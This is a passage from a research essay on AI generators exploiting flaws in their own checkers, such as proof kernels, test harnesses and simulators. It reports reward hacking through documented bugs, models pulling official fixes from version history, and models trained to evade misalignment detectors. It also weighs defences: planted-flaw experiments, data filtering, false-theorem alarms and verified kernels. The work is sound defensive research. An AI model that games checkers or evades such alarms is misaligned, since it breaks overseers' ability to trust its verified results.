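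Fujinuma and colleagues also compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar but little-known game. No model shortened its Pokémon starting run by more than 1%, whereas the two best models shortened their Tuxemon run by 6–7%. But four of the ten models never completed the Tuxemon task with their own edits, while all ten produced at least one faster Pokémon run. The starting runs probably left different amounts of room for improvement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having read about Pokémon. It also can't show much about glitches, because the Pokémon record used for comparison comes from a category that forbids them.

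Feedback had a much clearer effect. When agents could test up to 200 versions of a run before submitting one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cut its SuperTux time from 9,428 frames to 1,847, within 7% of the human record. GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record on the first level of Super Mario Land after testing 220,000 versions over about 114 hours. Given enough attempts, agents can evidently reach near-record times by searching, regardless of what they recall from training data.

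Models use remembered facts about games without being asked, and those facts can be wrong for the version they are playing. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) recounts that the player must buy a drink for a thirsty guard in the original Pokémon Red and Blue, but the guard wants an item called Tea in later remakes. While playing Blue, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went looking for the Tea, which doesn't exist in that game. According to PC Gamer, this search was one reason its first complete run took more than 813 hours.

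In the same project, Gemini apparently failed to recall a documented bug. In the original games, the player has to talk to a certain enemy twice to get a key, which the later Yellow version fixed. The developer's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), says that telling Gemini about this was the only specific hint it received. The Decoder also reported that the only direct hint was about a known bug. Many walkthroughs presumably mention the bug, so Gemini may well have read about it. Because the developer stepped in, nobody can tell whether Gemini would eventually have remembered it.

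The Tea episode suggests that recall could work poorly against a simulator that has changed since people wrote about it. A model might produce a design meant to exploit a bug that the developers fixed years ago, and that design would score badly. The model can drop the idea after it gets the score.

### What models remember about engineering simulators

Evidence from engineering is even less direct. In *SimulCost*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked five models, the newest being GPT-5, to choose settings such as grid resolution for 11 physics simulators. The models' first guesses, which had to come from prior knowledge, met the accuracy requirement in 45–62% of cases, depending on the model. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, the models succeeded in 66–81%. Feedback helped most with settings specific to one simulator, where first guesses tended to be poor. If bugs follow the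 same pattern, models will remember general weaknesses such as tunnelling much better than a particular fault listed in one engine's bug tracker.

*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) tested memory more directly, though for designs rather than bugs. Models designed instruments that guide beams of neutrons, and a public simulator called McStas was used to score the results. McStas comes with example files for many published instruments. When asked to write 16 reference designs from memory, Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced one, and it then failed the task of building that instrument. In an early trial, by contrast, four of seven runs opened the reference file using permitted tools.

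Ding and Do also scored fixed designs, chosen without looking at the problem. For one type of instrument, they opened two pinholes as wide as possible every time. This passed 8 of 25 test problems, once with 11,992 times the target score, because the main beam leaked around the barrier meant to stop it and the detector counted it as signal. The simulation of the beam was correct, and the fault was in the scoring. Since a fixed design exploited the fault on about a third of the problems, a trained model that submitted wide-open pinholes would not necessarily know about it. Attributing an exploit to knowledge requires a baseline like this.

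The strongest current models may have little need to recall a simulator's errors from training, because they can find them by reading its code. Hwang and colleagues made seven alterations to a simulator of the systems that run language models, then asked 13 models which of four designs would perform best. No model could have read about these alterations in training. In each pair of problems, the same alteration made the simulator rank the wrong design first in one problem, and in the other changed its predictions but not which design ranked first.

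GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of 87 attempts at a pair, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65. Every other model solved both in fewer than half. In a further test, GPT-6.1 Sol and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well or better with only the simulator's code and settings as when they were also given its results. A generator needs much the same skill to exploit a simulator, since it has to work out which designs an error favours. But the models were trying to pick the design that was really best, so the experiment measures their ability and not whether they would be inclined to exploit an error. In about a quarter of the responses that identified the error, the model still chose the wrong design.

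### An experiment that would measure recall

No one appears to have published an experiment that asks models to name a physics engine's known bugs and then counts how often their designs exploit those bugs. Researchers could take an open-source engine with a bug that its developers have described and fixed, write design tasks in which exploiting the bug earns a high score, and run each design in both the old and fixed versions. A design that does well only in the old version benefited from the bug, whether or not the model targeted it.

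The model would first have to list the old version's bugs without web access. It would then submit designs without seeing the engine's code or any scores, because feedback would let it find the bug by search. If it exploited the bug often when the prompt named the engine and version, but rarely when the prompt used an invented name for the same engine, the most likely explanation would be that it recalled the bug from training data.

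A planted bug would give a cleaner comparison, because researchers could use synthetic document fine-tuning to produce two copies of the model, only one of which was trained on documents describing the bug.

Such a test could take little computing time. If the informed copy exploited the bug in one design out of 1,000, a sample of 3,000 designs would have a 95% chance of containing at least one case. NeutronGym runs a typical McStas simulation in about 33 milliseconds, so checking 3,000 such designs in two versions of a simulator would take a little over three minutes on one processor core. Larger engineering simulations can take hours each, so researchers would have to settle for far fewer designs or choose a bug that the informed model exploits more often.

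## Testing and restoring a checker's independence

For most of the exploits described so far, nobody has established whether the model recalled the flaw from its training data, worked it out during the task or found it by accident. Developers are unlikely to train a large model twice, with and without the documents about a flaw, so researchers need cheaper comparisons, none of which fully replaces that test.

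### Using publication dates

A model can't recall a report written after its training cut-off. Researchers can therefore install an old version of a checker, block internet access and see whether a model exploits flaws that became public only after its cut-off. Lean suits this test because its release notes date each fix. On 22 July 2026, Lean published the fix for the bug that Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the fix for the Collatz bug followed six days later, so version 4.32.0 contains both bugs. If a model with a June cut-off exploits either one, it didn't learn about that bug from the official report.

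A model with a later cut-off might exploit the same bugs more often simply because it is a better model. To allow for this, the test also needs a flaw that nobody has published, such as one the researchers planted themselves:

| Invented example | Older model exploits it | Newer model exploits it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw published between the two cut-offs | 1 in 1,000 | 16 in 1,000 | 16-fold |
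| Flaw never published | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 | 4-fold |

General improvement would explain a fourfold increase. The remaining factor of 16 ÷ 4 = 4, or 2 bits, would come from training on text about the published flaw.

The correction works only if general improvement affects both flaws equally, and it may not, because models also differ in their later training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) finds that, on identical tasks, DeepSeek-V3 hacked substantially less than its sibling R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. If such training mainly makes models better at one type of exploit, and the published flaw is of that type, the improvement will look like recall in the test.

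Cut-off dates are also imprecise. Developers may add newer text in later stages of training, and people sometimes discuss a flaw on a forum before anyone files a report. The training data may also describe an older flaw so similar that the date of the new report hardly matters.

### Controlling or searching the training text

Researchers can be sure what two models were trained on by training the models themselves. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for a different subject in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, after removing text related to biological threats from some of the datasets.

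Adding documents to an existing model is much cheaper, but a later training stage can spoil the comparison if its data contains more mentions of the flaw. Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University trained their models on about 47,000 documents about the pytest exploits. To guard against later mentions, they removed examples from the next stage's data if they contained terms such as "reward hack" or the names of functions that the exploits use.

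The control model also needs a chance to hack. Jose and Stastny patched every hole for some of their control models, as the UK AI Security Institute did, so those controls can't show whether a model needs the documents to learn to hack.

Researchers also have to confirm that the informed model learned about the flaw, and a poorly designed quiz can mislead them. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a four-option multiple-choice biology test, where random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Open-ended questions avoid this problem but can underestimate what a model has learned, since its answer may not mention the flaw.

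With an open model, anyone can search the original training data too. Golechha and colleagues chose Olmo 3 partly because its developers publish the whole training process, along with copies of the model saved at each stage. Some of the models occasionally mentioned the pytest exploits before being trained on the synthetic documents. Researchers could search the original training data for descriptions of those exploits, then test the saved copies to see whether the model began to mention them after the stage that included the descriptions.

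Finding a description of a checker's weakness in the training data doesn't prove that the model used it, and a model may know of a weakness even if the search finds no description, because searches can miss paraphrases and translations. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes how researchers got basic French out of an early language model whose training data had seemed to contain none.

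### An experiment with planted flaws

One could also plant a new flaw in a checker alongside a famous one and count how often a model uses each. But if the model uses the famous flaw more, that flaw may just be easier to exploit. Swapping which flaw is familiar to the model solves this problem.

Researchers would plant two new flaws, A and B, in the same test harness and write the same number of synthetic documents about each. One copy of a model reads about A, a second reads about B, and a third reads about harmless features of the harness. Each copy then submits 20,000 programs without seeing the harness's code or any verdicts. A strict evaluator, which submissions can't tamper with, helps to count the uses of each flaw. The results might look like this:

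| Invented example | Uses of flaw A | Uses of flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that read about A | 20 | 2 |
| Copy that read about B | 2 | 20 |
| Copy that read about neither | 2 | 2 |

The first two copies were trained on equal amounts of text about hacking, so a general change in their tendency to hack should affect both flaws. Each flaw is familiar to one copy and new to the other, so any difference in difficulty between the flaws also cancels out. Together, the two copies used the familiar flaw 40 times and the unfamiliar one 4 times, a factor of 10, or about 3.3 bits. The 95% range is roughly 1.9 to 5.3 bits if the submissions are independent.

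The third copy tests whether reading about one flaw helps a model find another. Counts as low as two would reveal only a very large effect. Detecting a doubling would take several hundred thousand submissions per copy.

Synthetic documents are far more concentrated than real discussion of a flaw, so the experiment would probably overstate what a model learns from ordinary text. But it could understate the problem if the models recognise the test. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their misaligned models that it was being evaluated, its misaligned behaviour fell more than when they told it to act ethically. They tried this on only two models and aren't confident in the effect, but the result is still a good reason to make the tasks look like ordinary work.

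### Repairing the flaw

The obvious remedy for a documented flaw in a checker is to fix it, but even after the fix, the flaw report shows where the mistake was and therefore where similar ones might be.

Suppose a generator exploits a documented flaw in 1% of its proposals. Fixing the flaw reduces this to zero, but the report describing it raises the generator's chance of finding and exploiting a related flaw from one in a million to one in 10,000. The fix was worth making because it cut the risk per proposal by a factor of 100, but the risk is still 100 times higher than if nobody had described the flaw.

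Repairs that rule out a whole class of mistakes leave an attacker with fewer known flaws to reuse. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. A Claude agent made 48 files modelled on known security flaws in zlib and ran about 106 million automated tests with unusual input. None of this exposed a memory error in lean-zip's own code, and Claude judged that Lean's type system had made the old kinds of flaw impossible.

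### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

Developers could instead keep a checker or its tests private, so that no description of the flaws gets into the training data. Cryptographers have long warned against relying on this kind of secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, provided the key remains secret. After a leak, an army can replace a key much more easily than the whole system.

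A proof kernel has no secret key and should reject every invalid proof, however much the attacker knows. Keeping its code secret would mainly hide mistakes from people who might report them. Outsiders can inspect the public code of Lean, nanoda and Rocq, and have found many of their recent bugs that way.

The particular inputs a test suite tries are something like a cryptographic key, because its developers can publish how the harness works and keep the inputs private. But each yes-or-no verdict reveals up to one bit about those inputs, and a generator in training may receive many thousands of verdicts. In the best case for the generator, ten verdicts are enough to pick out one flaw from a list of 1,000, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

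Secret tests therefore need to be replaced often. TESTJACK, by Yao and colleagues, examines each submission and then writes new tests for it. The method is public, but the tests can't be in the generator's training data because they didn't exist yet. Auditing every submission is expensive, so the researchers also tried auditing a random sample and reusing the resulting tests on the other submissions for the same task. On three benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the faulty submissions found by full audits, at 15.4% of the cost.

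TESTJACK keeps a new test only if a known correct solution passes it, so it can't check work on a problem that nobody has solved. The AI model that writes the tests is also a checker with its own weaknesses, and future generators may learn about them from training data.

Keeping a checker's flaw secret doesn't remove a generator's general knowledge of how checkers fail. In EleutherAI's experiment, GPT-OSS-20B used types of exploit that were missing from its training examples, although clues in the problem descriptions helped. A generator trained on text about SWE-bench could try the same configuration file on a private harness that uses pytest.

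### Filtering the training data

Another option is to publish the flaws but keep their descriptions out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biology. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of the training data to avoid losing as many harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

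The filtered models showed much less knowledge of biological threats than the unfiltered one but did about as well on other subjects. They were also resistant to relearning the material during 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about it.

Knowledge of a checker's flaws is probably harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of a field of biology. A model needs a great deal of text to learn the biology, but a paragraph may be enough to explain a flaw. Knowledge of flaws is also harder to separate from useful knowledge. Ordinary software projects contain many conftest.py files, and a model that had never seen one would be worse at writing tests.

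*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling as a critical problem, because developers have to classify an enormous number of documents. It discusses methods that direct knowledge of a topic into a chosen set of the model's weights, which developers can then remove. These methods tolerate some labelling errors because the chosen weights also tend to absorb unlabelled text on the topic. Developers could also filter individual tokens, which would let them keep a long discussion of Lean in the training data and remove only the few sentences that explain an exploit.

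A filter can miss some documents and still be useful. If 300 documents describe a flaw and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each, the chance of catching them all is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. On average, it would miss 15. The models Berglund and colleagues tested often needed many paraphrases of a fact before they acted on it, so 15 descriptions might have little effect, though larger models may need fewer.

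Authors can make filtering easier by marking their documents. Some AI benchmark files include a unique string of characters and a request that AI developers exclude any document containing it from training data. Lean's developers could do this with their public collection of exploits. But the marker works only if AI developers cooperate, and people who describe the exploits elsewhere will usually leave it out.

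O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about biology. This gave no convincing benefit beyond filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about real biology. Publishing fake bug reports is therefore not a promising way to protect a checker.

Filtering can also affect a model's inclinations, as Tice and colleagues found when they removed discussion of AI from the training data. But it can't stop a model from discovering a flaw or from looking one up during a task. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well. Adding a technique that disrupts the model's processing of the topic reduced this, but no defence they tested withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt.

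A coding agent may not need the internet to find a task's answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that a model working on a task from Django, a web programming framework, used the project's version history to display the official fix. In other tasks, models copied finished code from build folders and duplicate source directories. The developers removed these files and protected the tests from changes. These models found answers rather than flaws in a checker, but an agent with this kind of access can often read the checker's code too.

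### False theorems as alarms

In May 2025 GasStationManager suggested a way to detect false accepts without knowing which flaw caused them. Trainers mix statements they know to be false into the theorems a model has to prove. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker has a flaw. Trainers can also include both a statement and its negation, which works even if nobody knows which is true.

If a model exploits a flaw in one in 1,000 attempts at these false theorems, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of triggering an alarm and 3,000 have a 95% chance. The theorems need to be plausible because, as Rute pointed out, a language model may not even try to prove something blatantly false. DeepSeek's "apply?" trick would probably have triggered an alarm because it avoided the mathematics altogether, but a mistake that makes one particular statement too easy would not.

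Trainers also have to decide how to reward attempts at false theorems. A false theorem has no valid proof, so a successful exploit will often be the only success in its group, and GRPO would then reinforce it strongly. Penalizing exploits could teach the model to avoid them only on statements that look false. It would be safer to give every attempt at a false theorem the same reward, whether or not the checker accepts it. GRPO would then have no difference in reward to reinforce, and trainers could still spot an exploit when the checker accepts a proof.

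GasStationManager worried that discarding the models that trigger alarms might leave models that have "evolved" to avoid the alarms. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* considers a similar problem. In its example, only 10% of attempts to train an aligned model succeed, and a test classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned models correctly. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass.

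A developer who discards every model that fails the test and starts again therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time. If the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, the chance of an aligned model would probably stay at about 10%, according to the post, because training would mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment.

The same reasoning applies to false theorems. Suppose 20 out of 100 training runs produce a model that exploits the checker, and 18 of these models do so on any statement while 2 do so only on true ones. Discarding the 18 leaves 82 models, of which 2 exploit the checker. GasStationManager's worry is justified in that both remaining exploiters avoid the alarms, but the share of models that exploit the checker has fallen from 20% to 2.4%.

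This assumes that developers start each new run afresh. If they keep adjusting the same training method until the alarms stop, they may optimise for models that avoid the alarms. The benefit also depends on how well the test separates aligned models from the others, and on how common aligned models are. In the post's own example, if only 1% of models are aligned and these are twice as likely to pass as the others, only about 2% of those that pass will be aligned. One reader added that different training ideas may tend to succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less.

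A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should train on some measures of alignment and keep others out of training, because the measures they leave out determine how well they can evaluate the result. False theorems are most useful when kept out of training, since they are meant to reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the reward.

### Formally verified checkers

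A more ambitious remedy is to prove mathematically that a checker accepts only valid proofs. Knowing about past flaws would then be of little use against the parts the proof covers. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Candle* for a version of the proof assistant HOL Light. They proved that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. Their theorem covers the machine code as well as the source code.

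Candle can't simply replace Lean's kernel, because Lean uses a different and more complicated logic. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker for Lean written in Lean, so that people can prove things about it. The checker could already handle Lean's whole mathematics library, taking 20–50% longer than the official kernel, but the proof of its correctness had only begun.

That work relied on several unproved conjectures. One is that if an expression has two types, Lean's rules must treat those types as equal. Carneiro had earlier published a proof of this but then found an error in it. By July 2026, the verification still didn't cover inductive types, which Lean's own kernel had mishandled in the Collatz case.

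Lean now comes with kernels that de Moura describes as verified, but a proof that a kernel is correct can leave things out. Someone also has to check the proof itself, and Abrahamsson and colleagues used another proof assistant, HOL4. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that verifying a system within its own logic doesn't settle whether to trust it. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so researchers expect to need an extra axiom.

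The paper also describes gaps that earlier verification work on HOL Light had left open. In one, the programming language allowed text to change after its creation, so somebody could alter a theorem's statement after the kernel had approved it. Later work closed this gap.

The software around a verified program can also fail. The attack on lean-zip exposed two bugs outside the code that lean-zip's proofs covered. The first was in the part that reads the sizes listed in a ZIP file. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

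The second bug was in Lean's runtime. When a program requests memory for a byte array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request is close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, the sum overflows and the program gets only about 23 bytes. It may then read far more data into that memory than will fit. Lean4lean uses this runtime too, so a proof about lean4lean's source code wouldn't protect it from every such error.

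Even a flawless kernel doesn't control what its users see. The string-slicing flaw Trail of Bits used in its nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, which already included the summer's kernel fixes. Comparator reduces how much other software people have to trust, but some program still has to export the proof and report the result.

A proof about machine code also assumes that the processor's behavior matches its mathematical model. No verified kernel can check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant. Candle would accept the equivalent of Xu's proof that √2 = 2, because the redefined statement is true.

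### Assuming the generator knows everything public

Developers who can't establish independence can assume that the generator has read everything public about the checker. Let p* be the highest false-accept rate that a generator of a given ability could achieve with this knowledge if it always tried to cheat. The chance of at least one false accept among n proposals is then at most np*, however often the generator tries to cheat.

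To estimate p*, developers can give a model at least as capable as the generator the checker's code and all the published bug reports, and ask it to attack. If N independent attacks all fail, p* is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Keeping the total risk for 100 proposals below 1% therefore requires

3 × 100/N ≤ 0.01,

or at least 30,000 failed attacks. In practice many attacks will resemble one another, so the developers would need more. They would also have to repeat the exercise for each stronger generator and after each important bug report. The bound doesn't cover a generator that learns from the checker's verdicts as it goes.

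The bound is of little use for today's test suites. Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 of 8,862 submissions had passed the official tests despite violating a requirement, a false-accept rate of about 17% without any instruction to cheat. At that rate, the bound np exceeds 1 after six proposals. Simulators have a similar problem whenever a design's apparent advantage is smaller than the simulator's error.

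Proof checkers come much closer to making the assumption practical, especially when several kernels check the same exported proof, because a bug in one kernel is often absent from another. But a single proof can exploit a different bug in each kernel, as Kumar's did, so each of the 30,000 attacks would have to target all the kernels at once.
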